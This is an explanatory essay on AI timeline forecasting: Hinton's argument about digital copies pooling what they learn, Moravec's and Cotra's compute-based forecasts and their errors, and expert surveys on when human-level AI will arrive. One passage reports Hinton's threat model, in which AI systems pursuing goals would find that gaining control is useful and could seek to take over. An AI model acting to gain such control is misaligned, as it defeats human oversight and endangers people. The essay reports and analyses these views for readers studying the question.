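This comparison overstates the machines' advantage. The 100 bits are an estimate of the information a listener gets from a sentence, whereas the trillion bits are the raw size of a message with a lot of repetition and noise. Engineers have compressed such messages several hundredfold with little loss of accuracy. But even if only a thousandth of the message is useful, the copies still communicate 20 million times faster than the speaker.

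Faster communication does not speed up learning by the same factor. Averaging the changes from N copies reduces their random error only by a factor of √N, so 10,000 copies make it 100 times smaller. Copies trained on similar material also gain less from sharing their changes.

The amount of text a model trains on shows both the strength and the limits of Hinton's argument. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for sixty years takes in about 660 million words, or 880 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 17,000 times as many. Dividing the work among many chips makes training on that much text practical. But people learn to talk and reason from a tiny fraction of that text, with help from their other senses. Brains still seem to learn far more from each example, although digital models acquire more knowledge in total.

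### Leaving Google and warning the public

Hinton announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google. He cited his age, 75, and his new view of digital intelligence, and he also wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month, he and hundreds of other experts signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Hinton's warnings combined the hardware argument with Bostrom's point that gaining control helps with almost any goal. He expected people to build machines that could choose their own intermediate goals, and he expected those machines to discover that control is useful. Destroying a computer would not destroy the model, because another computer could run it. Brown quotes Hinton as saying, "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us."

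Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and has continued to warn about AI. He puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). In 2025 he proposed designing AI with "maternal instincts", because a baby is a rare example of a less intelligent being that can control a more intelligent one. In his January 2026 lecture he said that nearly all experts expected superintelligence within 20 years, and he called for an international network of institutes to share ways of making AI not want to take over. In October he joined 400 scientists who called for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

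Hinton also believes that today's AI systems are conscious, though he rarely says so because it puts people off his other warnings. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in 2026 that language-model researchers are making "interactive fiction", not beings. Lichtenberg thinks much of the urgency would disappear if Hinton were wrong about consciousness, but the argument about copying would be unaffected, because copies can pool what they learn whether or not they are conscious.

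### How much of the change was about hardware

Hardware is central to Hinton's explanation of his change of mind. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he says he had always believed that more brain-like AI would be smarter, and then "suddenly realized" that digital systems had something much better than our brains.

Hardware cannot explain when Hinton changed his mind, though. Digital computers could copy their memories exactly long before 2023, and Google was already training networks by pooling updates from many copies a decade earlier. The strong performance of language models was new. The New York Times reported that his view began to change in 2022, as Google and OpenAI built systems using much more data. The magazine Noema links his "epiphany" to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a month after TIME dates the epiphany. Two days after the New York Times interview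 appeared, Hinton cited GPT-4's first signs of common-sense reasoning. Probably the models' performance convinced him that something important had happened, and copying gave him a way to explain it and a reason to expect more.

His view of whether people could control a more intelligent machine had changed much less. In 2015 he told The New Yorker that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He described himself as "in the camp that is hopeless", mainly because he expected governments to use AI to terrorize people. He continued his research anyway because, he said, the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". His new view of hardware therefore seems to have affected his sense of urgency more than his opinion about control. A danger he had placed after 2070 might now arrive by the early 2040s.

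### Whether the new forecast is better founded

Hinton based both his old and new forecasts on how the machines work. He originally expected brain-like machines to do better because the brain was the best learner known, but nobody could say which of its features mattered. His new view has better evidence. Companies train models every day by pooling updates from many copies of a model, engineers can measure how much data the copies exchange, and anyone can check that a chatbot knows about more subjects than any one person.

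The evidence for what he infers from this is weaker. Sharing explains how a model can know so much, but not whether it will have good judgement or original ideas. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence that models can have original ideas, and copying probably helped, because thousands of copies can attempt problems in parallel and pool what they learn from their successes. But Hinton now expects much of the future progress to come from a different and less tested mechanism, in which models reason about contradictions in their own beliefs. He thinks this could make them far smarter without much more data.

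Copies of a model also share less of what they learn than Hinton sometimes suggests. He has said that whenever one model learns something, all the others know it. That is true while a company is training a model, but the copies that customers use normally have fixed weights, so what one works out in a conversation does not reach the others unless the company later trains on it.

The averaging formula also gives no reason to expect general-purpose AI in 20 years rather than 5 or 50, and Hinton's dates have been wrong in both directions. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still need them. In late May 2026, according to Lichtenberg, he predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade, which already looked cautious by the end of that year. His forecast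 of general-purpose AI in "20 years or less" runs until 2043. His old forecast of 2070 at the earliest could be right only if AI now took more than four decades to close whatever gaps remain.

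## Forecasts from the brain's computing power

Hinton compared the number of connections in a brain and in a chatbot, but he did not use the comparison to forecast a date. Others have tried to do so since the 1970s by estimating how much computing the brain does and using the falling price of computers to predict when a machine that powerful will become affordable. Forecasters call a biological quantity used this way a biological anchor. Most of them expected ordinary hardware to be enough once there was more of it, so their record is a useful comparison for claims that AI needs a different kind.

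### Moravec's estimate from the retina

While working on computer vision in the early 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec saw that his mainframe was far too slow even for that. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only the theory was missing. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he first put the brain at about 10¹² operations per second, a million times more than AI researchers' computers could perform. In 1974 he calculated that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could close the gap in about ten years by linking a million microprocessors. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he still thought machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade".

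Nobody paid for such a project, and in the 1980s he made a more careful estimate from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Researchers understood it better than most of the brain, and Moravec knew how many instructions a vision program needed to do the same job. The retina looks for edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each point, so matching the retina takes:

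100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ for the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he scaled by volume instead, because the brain's neurons tend to be much larger than the retina's. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴. Both estimates assume that the rest of the brain computes about as densely as the retina, and nobody knows whether it does. Both are also for efficient programs that do the work of whole groups of neurons. Simulating every neuron would take far more computing power, as the roadmap for brain emulation showed.

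Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make him about equal to Deep Blue. The computing needed for a given level of chess later fell. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a phone, won a tournament at grandmaster level while examining about a ten-thousandth as many positions per second as Deep Blue.

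### What Moravec predicted for 2010

In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. He thought machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected robots that reason like people to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and in *Rise of the Robots* he wrote that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Later writers often describe his 2010 hardware forecast as a prediction of human-level AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) does so, as does a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, in which an imaginary Moravec makes the prediction.

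His hardware forecasts were good.

| Forecast made | Operations per second | Machine | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | 2004, for about $6 million |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 | About 2020, with a $399 graphics card |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Largest supercomputers | About 2008 | 2005 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Computer costing about $1,000 | 2020s | Nearly, with a $2,000 graphics card in 2025 |

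The $6 million machine was a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech. Yudkowsky's dialogue dates the first supercomputer at 10¹³ operations per second to 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, and by 2008 the record was about a hundred times that speed. The graphics cards reach these speeds only on parallel arithmetic, which is less flexible than the instructions Moravec counted but is what neural networks need.

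One reason human-level AI did not follow when the supercomputers arrived is that training a model takes far more computing than running it. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. A machine that performs 10¹³ operations a second would have needed more than 300 years for that. To produce a token, GPT-3 needs about two operations for each of its 175 billion parameters, so the same machine could in principle have run it at nearly 30 tokens a second. Moravec partly anticipated this difference in 1998, when he expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the robots' own computers, and then copy the results into every robot. However, he based his forecast dates on the power of the computer inside the robot.

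He also got the order of events wrong. In 1991 he expected general-purpose robots that could cook gourmet meals and clean bathrooms to arrive between 2000 and 2010, and human-like reasoning to follow three decades later. By 2026 machines were proving theorems, but no robot on sale could reliably do both chores.

Others used the same method around the turn of the century. Bostrom (1998) argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* from the brain's processing power and hardware trends that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each expected human-level AI in the late 2020s. Those dates look much more plausible in 2026 than they did to most people at the time. But the same kind of reasoning produced Moravec's hopes for the 1980s, so it can't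 be the only reason the later forecasts look plausible.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI would probably need roughly human-level ability. Cotra improved on Moravec mainly by estimating the computing power needed for training. *Biological Anchors*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), explains her method.

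Cotra started from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who put the brain's computing power at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The middle of that range comes from about 10¹⁵ synapses that each pass on about one signal a second, with one FLOP per signal. Cotra assumed that an AI would use its computing power a tenth as efficiently as the brain, so it would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A Japanese supercomputer could already do 10¹⁷, but Cotra's figure was only for running the model, not training it. She supposed that the model would have 10¹⁵ parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, and used earlier projects to estimate how much computing it would take to train.

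The answer depended on the horizon, her term for how long a model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. A program that guesses the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that learns to run a company might not get any for years. She considered horizons of minutes, hours and years, and each step up multiplied the training computation by about a thousand. She also used three other anchors and gave each of the six a weight.

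| Anchor | What it assumes | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, within years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Lifetime | As much computing as a brain does while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Evolution | As much as all animals' nervous systems have ever done | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
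| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 per cent, and the other 10 per cent covers the possibility that none of the anchors is right. The lifetime figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second multiplied by a billion seconds. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal, which treats every animal as a tiny worm. Larger animals are so rare that they hardly change the total.

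She then estimated when somebody could pay for it. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, many times the output of the world economy. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. If both halved every two and a half years, each would cut the cost by a factor of 256 by 2040, bringing it down to about $150 billion. She expected budgets to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, so she thought somebody might spend over $100 billion on a single training run by 2040.

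Her full calculation replaced each of these round numbers with a range and combined all the anchors. It gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. When Alexander changed several weights and growth rates to values he preferred, the 50 per cent date moved only to about 2065. He was still uneasy, because the anchors differed by a factor of 10¹⁷, yet four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050, which was also when most other forecasters expected AI.

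### The error in the growth rate

By 2026, the median forecast of 2052 looked about twenty years too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) traced most of the error to one number. It relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had checked Tom Davidson's related 2023 model against data from Epoch AI. Davidson's model added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development.

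Effective compute is the amount of computing in the largest training runs multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If an algorithm gets the same result with a third of the FLOP, effective compute triples even on the same chips. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but according to Epoch's figures, it grew by a factor of 10.7. The amount of computing alone grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, as much as Cotra had expected from computing and algorithms together, and algorithms became about three times as efficient every year.

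Alexander describes the distance that AI had to cover as about twelve powers of ten. At a growth rate of r times a year, that takes 12/log₁₀(r) years:

- at 3.6 times a year, 12/0.556 ≈ 22 years
- at 10.7 times a year, 12/1.029 ≈ 12 years

Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, the slower rate gives a date of 2042 and the faster one 2032. This ten-year difference explains only part of the gap between 2052 and the dates people now discuss. Cotra also expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025 and eventually level off at about 1 per cent of national income, which would have made her date later still.

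When Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model, the forecast date for AI that could do all economic work moved from 2040 to about 2030. Faster growth rates, which Alexander credits for the change, moved the date only to late 2034 by themselves. The rest came from a much lower estimate of how much computing full automation needs. Crox based that estimate on a guess, much less certain than Epoch's data, that the systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks.

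Cotra's worst mistake was about algorithms, which she expected to become only about 30 per cent more efficient each year. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that in 2019 a network could match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy with 1/44 of the training computation, an efficiency gain of about 70 per cent a year. She chose a lower rate because she thought progress would be slower on a broad goal than on a narrow test that many researchers were working on. According to Alexander, later research found the opposite, that progress is much faster at the frontier, where there is more left to discover, than on an old task that has become easy.

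Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this in a critique at the time, complaining that she had spent her effort on the wrong parts of the model. His main objection was that the whole forecast depended on computing continuing to get cheaper. That dependence has mattered less than he expected. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, objected that Cotra had used fixed values for some important rates. If she had used ranges, her forecast would have put more probability on early dates.

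The anchors mattered less, because with growth of 10.7 times a year, a thousandfold error in the computing required moves the date by only three years. The lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP has already failed, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 with roughly thirty times that much computing and GPT-4 was not human-level AI. One reason may be that people inherit, through evolution, some of what an AI has to learn. Alexander thinks the most plausible anchor is a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, and he found that using only that anchor would hardly change the forecast.

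### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole method. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on three things:

1. how much computing power is available over time
2. how fast people's knowledge of algorithms and cognition improves
3. how much computing power it takes to build human-level AI at each level of knowledge.

Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph. He thought the second was much harder to measure and that people knew almost nothing about the third. Ignorance of either is enough to ruin the forecast. He compared Moravec's position to knowing that the intelligence needed to destroy the world falls by one IQ point every eighteen months, but not knowing its current level. Someone in that position could be sure that the danger was growing, but could not say when it would arrive.

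He also doubted that the brain was a good guide to how much computing power AI needs. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do most of its work in parallel. One fast processor can do the work of many slow ones by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. He estimated that the brain's computation uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. He concluded that people who understood intelligence well enough could build it with fewer operations than a brain uses, which may be true but doesn't tell us when they will do it either.

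Yudkowsky expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, and suspected that the GPT design of the time would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4. So far no new method has replaced neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. Developers have added important techniques, such as training models to reason at length before they answer, but more computing has continued to produce better models fairly predictably. Yudkowsky was right that ignorance of the second factor could spoil a forecast, since Cotra was wrong about algorithms. The third factor is still uncertain. He was also right that AI would probably come sooner than 2050. He had reasoned that either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones before then, and the existing methods succeeded.

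He also made fun of Cotra's date of 2050 because it was thirty years from 2020, and the writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasts always put AI thirty years away. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that the rule fitted past forecasts only loosely, and that "a few decades" had been a reasonable answer for the last few decades. Anyone who predicted in 2000 that AI was thirty years away may turn out to have been about right.

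Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the method's purpose. On his reading, Cotra had calculated when one very expensive way of building AI would become affordable. Somebody would probably have built AI that way or found a cheaper way by then, so the calculation gave a rough latest date rather than a prediction of the year. This addresses the objection that AI might come by another route. It doesn't address Yudkowsky's doubt that the expensive route would work at all, though progress with the same methods since 2021 has weakened that doubt.

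A latest date is also much easier to get right than a central one. Nothing since 2020 has contradicted Karnofsky's version, but faster progress than expected could hardly have done so. Cotra knew that her figures might be too late, but she offered them as a central estimate because she thought other difficulties roughly balanced this. The date 2052 now looks poor as a central estimate, and by 2022 Cotra had moved her own to 2040.

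### Whether ordinary hardware is running out

All these forecasts assume that computing keeps getting cheaper or that people keep paying for more of it. In December 2025, Tim Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that both will soon stop. Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let large models run on small machines. He argued that no hardware would ever supply enough computing power, not that AI needs a different kind of hardware.

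He began with the bottleneck between processor and memory that Hillis had tried to remove. Smaller transistors let a chip do more arithmetic but do much less to speed up the movement of data to and from memory, so engineers could easily build a chip that calculates faster than its memory can supply data. Dettmers thinks graphics chips reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as faster memory and storing each number in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. He expected the remaining gains, from connecting chips better within a rack, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

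He also argued that each equal step of progress in AI requires a multiple of the resources used for the last. In his view, exponential improvement in chips had supplied those resources, and without it developers would have to spend more. He thought scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. Hennessy (2026) shares part of this worry in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*. He estimated that demand for computing was growing about twice as fast as the performance of graphics chips, and thought that enlarging existing models was unlikely to be enough for AGI.

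Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that rents out computing for AI, published a reply a week later, which Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes. Fu pointed out that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that running models often uses less than 10 per cent. He also argued that the models of 2025 had been trained on older chips, so nobody had yet seen what clusters of more than 100,000 new ones could do.

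Fu's first point is weaker than it sounds. Raising chip utilization from 20 per cent to 100 per cent would give five times as much computing, but the computing used in training runs has been growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, so the gain would supply only about fifteen months of growth. His second point has held up well. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a cluster of the size he described, and 2026 brought much larger advances than 2025. Dettmers was wrong to suggest that there might be no meaningful improvement after Google's Gemini.

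Dettmers's claim about chips is harder to judge because it concerns performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice the total computing power. The average chip was therefore about a fifth more powerful, but it may also have cost more.

Even if Dettmers is right about chips, progress would not stop at once. Epoch AI's figures suggest that computing has become about 35 per cent cheaper each year. Without that, effective compute would still have grown nearly eightfold a year, through higher spending and better algorithms. But spending has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, and it can't keep up that pace for long. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to nearly $120 billion in five years. In a study for Google DeepMind, Epoch judged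 that developers could probably overcome the obstacles to continued growth until 2030. After that, Dettmers may well be right that growth in computing has to slow, and the question is how much AI will be able to do by then.

The claim in his title is still undecided, partly because he counts physical work as part of AGI. He argues that robots will have a limited effect because data about the physical world costs too much to collect. This is a separate objection, and better chips would not resolve it. He accepts that current AI is useful. In a January 2026 debate with Fu on the podcast *The End of GPU Scaling?*, he advised people to use AI agents or be left behind.

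### How forecasts about amount compared with claims about kind

Forecasters who relied on computing power were right about digital chips, which Penrose and the SyNAPSE engineers doubted. AI gained one human ability after another on these chips as they became cheaper and companies bought more of them. The forecasters did not know which programs would produce these gains. In 1991 Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots to run on "quite conventional computers", but he listed massive parallelism and neural networks, the method that later succeeded, among the fads that had failed on real problems.

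The forecasters' dates for AI were much less accurate than their dates for hardware. Moravec's early hopes were decades too early, and Cotra's median is probably decades too late. But the error in a numerical forecast can be measured, and Crox could correct much of Cotra's by replacing a few of her numbers. The claim that a computer would never converse like a person could not be corrected in a similar way once computers did so.

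The two approaches also had different implications for risk. In 2020 Cotra forecast a one in ten chance of transformative AI by 2031, so anyone who trusted the forecast had good reason to start preparing, even though its central date was too late. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2022 that machines would never match human intelligence, which implied that no preparation was needed.

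## What expert surveys show about hardware beliefs and timelines

Moravec and Cotra published the calculations behind their dates. Most AI researchers have only given a date when asked, usually in a survey. A belief about hardware can affect one person's date. Hinton brought his forward by decades and gave his new view of digital computers as the reason. To show that such beliefs affected experts' dates in general, researchers would have to survey the same people about both. Few surveys have come close, and the two that compared people's favoured approaches with their dates reported no connection.

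### The polls of 1972 and 2006

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to produce "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives his results as 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for longer. It labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are more likely to be numbers of people. Michie also asked what brain research could contribute to machine intelligence, but the paper does not report the answers. About half of those who replied called the risk of machines taking over human affairs negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

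AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, marked fifty years since the workshop there that gave the field its name. The participants included the surviving members of that workshop, and they voted with wireless devices. Three of the questions asked for the earliest date at which:

- machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence"
- people would understand the brain's basic operations, or mental steps, well enough to simulate human thought
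- people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to do so.

| Answer | Simulate all of intelligence | Understand mental steps | Understand architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years, or already | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| 10 to 25 years | 2% | 10% | 14% |
| 25 to 50 years | 11% | 21% | 22% |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 21% | 14% |
| Number of answers | 123 | 89 | 110 |

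Four fifths of the voters thought that full simulation of human intelligence would take more than fifty years or never happen, but only about half said this of understanding the brain. If everyone who voted on architecture had also voted on simulation, at least 22 of the 50 people who said "never" to simulation expected scientists to understand the brain's architecture well enough some day. They must have thought that something else would stop machines. The three questions don't show whether that was the hardware or something like consciousness, which a voter might easily count as an "aspect of human intelligence".

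### A question about quantum computers

A survey at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers working on general AI, asked its 21 respondents whether AI would require quantum computing or hypercomputing, the ability to do uncomputable tasks. Neither the organizers' summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), nor AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports their answers. The median respondent gave a machine a 50 per cent chance of passing the Turing test by 2040.

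The survey also asked how the dates would change if general AI research received $100 billion a year, and the answers moved by only a few years. According to AI Impacts, a typing error made some forms say $1 billion, which makes the result less clear. Still, it is indirect evidence that respondents generally didn't see computing power as the main obstacle, since anyone who did should have expected so much money to help. Many thought instead that progress needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people, and several cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning against spending heavily on one approach. They underestimated what money could do, because higher spending on conventional chips has since been one of the main causes of progress.

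A little informal evidence suggests that few researchers thought AI needed quantum computers. In the forum discussion *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?*, the original poster had heard the idea only from "interested amateurs", never from an academic, and asked for counterexamples. One commenter gave David Pearce as one. Another guessed that most academics who believe in a quantum mind would also say that AI needs a quantum computer. Most people in the discussion thought the idea was wrong, so the discussion is a poor sample of opinion.

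### The Oxford survey of 2011

For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked people at a conference in Oxford when human-level AI would arrive and how closely it would resemble a brain. They received 35 forms, a response rate of about 41 per cent. They defined human-level AI as a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median estimate gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050.

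Of the 32 people who answered the question about resemblance, 8 expected the first such machine to be extremely close to biology, like a whole-brain emulation. Another 12 expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected a completely artificial one, as different from the brain as a plane is from a bird. Differences this small could easily arise by chance even if the three views were equally common, so none had a clear lead.

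Sandberg and Bostrom then tested about 120 pairs of answers for correlations and reported three significant ones, none of them between brain-likeness and dates. Because they tested so many pairs, they set a strict standard to avoid mistaking chance for a pattern. With so few respondents, a correlation had to reach nearly 0.6 (1 is a perfect match) to meet it. If believers in emulation had tended to give somewhat later dates, this survey would probably have missed it.

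One of the three correlations did involve dates. People who gave a later date for a 10 per cent chance also put more weight on a neutral outcome for humanity, with a correlation of 0.8. This fits the idea that people who expect AI late also expect it to matter less, but in a group this small, a few very late dates could account for much of the correlation.

The survey also asked respondents to name a milestone that would make them expect human-level AI within five years. About a third of the 24 answers mentioned emulating a brain, usually an animal's. Only one mentioned quantum computing, and it also listed much cheaper conventional computers and AI with a toddler's intelligence.

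### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey is the largest to cover both approaches and dates. They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...", and how likely the long-run result was to be extremely bad for humanity, meaning an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Mean probability of catastrophe |
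|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Conferences on general AI (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

Before giving dates, respondents ticked the approaches that might contribute most. Cognitive science came first with 47.9 per cent, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience with 42 per cent each. Artificial neural networks got 39.6 per cent and faster computing hardware got 37.3 per cent. Whole-brain emulation got 29 per cent overall, but 46 per cent in the AGI group and zero among the most-cited authors.

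The AGI group had many believers in emulation, the earliest median date and the greatest fear of catastrophe. The most-cited authors had no believers in emulation, a median date ten years later and much less fear. Belief in emulation probably doesn't explain the earlier dates, because Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches respondents chose and the dates they gave. The two groups differed in many other ways. For example, people who attend a conference on general AI have usually decided that it is worth working on now, whatever route they prefer.

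### Why the surveys could miss an effect

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because a respondent's choice of approach doesn't show what hardware they thought AI would need. Every method on Müller and Bostrom's list, including emulation, could run on ordinary digital chips. Even "faster computing hardware" could mean more of the same chips. The list did not include quantum computers, neuromorphic chips or living tissue, so someone who thought AI needed one of these could at best have ticked "other".

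Respondents also ticked between four and five options on average, so ticking emulation did not mean that someone thought AI depended on it. Some answers are hard to reconcile. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven said that AI would never have a 50 per cent chance of existing. Unless the others skipped the question about dates, more than twenty people gave a year for AI while also saying that no method would ever contribute to it.

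Belief in emulation can also lead to earlier or later forecasts. Markram expected a simulated human brain within ten years, while Hanson thought emulation was the quickest route but would take about a century. Both would have given the same survey answer about emulation, but their dates would partly cancel out. The correlation between belief in emulation and forecast date could therefore be close to zero, even though each man's date followed from his view of emulation.

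Claims that AI is impossible on digital computers are even harder to detect this way. Someone who is sure of such a claim and doubts that anyone will build the special hardware should answer "never". Müller and Bostrom had to leave those answers out of their averages because "never" is not a year. A correlation with dates would also leave out these people, whose beliefs about hardware would matter most.

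Some sceptics did not answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who had not replied, but got only three responses. These did not suggest that non-respondents expected AI later than respondents did, but three responses are too few to rule it out.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts by citations, and that the AGI group, made up of enthusiasts, was the largest and the most willing to answer. That group supplied 42 per cent of the answers and pulled the overall median to 2040, the same as its own, while the other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050.

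A study of published predictions also suggests that a person's field matters. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 dated predictions and reported that experts' dates looked the same as everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced this finding to a spreadsheet error. The column they had used to identify experts recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, and the same person could be counted as both an expert and a non-expert. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by field, 54 per cent of those from AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent of those from other AI researchers.

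The surveys therefore do not show that beliefs about hardware drove expert timelines, but they are too small and indirect to rule out an effect. They also do not show how many experts shared Searle's reason for dismissing the danger, because the questions covered how bad the outcome might be, but not respondents' reasons for their answers.

### Surveys since 2023

Recent surveys are larger but still provide little evidence about what experts believe about hardware. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report, AAAI (2025), which covers hardware and general AI in separate chapters. Its survey had 475 respondents, 67 per cent of them from academia, according to The Decoder. Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who wants a new learning algorithm on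 the same graphics chips could give the same answer as someone who wants a quantum computer.

Traders in a small play-money prediction market, *Will the first AI Superintelligence be installed on a classical computer*, gave a 70 per cent chance to a classical computer, 13 per cent to a quantum computer and 15 per cent to something else. These traders are not a sample of experts, and the market does not link their views on hardware to dates.

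A survey about timelines can reasonably leave out hardware. In notes on AI forecasting last updated in 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that people mostly care what machines can do, and that it is probably easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in twenty years than which kind of computer will do it. But a survey that leaves out hardware cannot show whether a belief about hardware influenced a respondent's date. Finding that out would require a large random sample of researchers who gave both a date and the probability that digital chips would be enough.

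### How the dates turned out

Most of the long-range dates have not arrived yet, but many already look too late. At AI@50, only 3 of the 123 voters chose the period from 2017 to 2031 for full simulation of human intelligence. In Oxford in 2011, the earliest date anyone gave for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2030. At AGI-09, the median date for passing the Turing test was 2040, but GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025. The organizers had encouraged respondents who asked about the test to think of a harder, one-hour version, so the error may be less than fifteen years.

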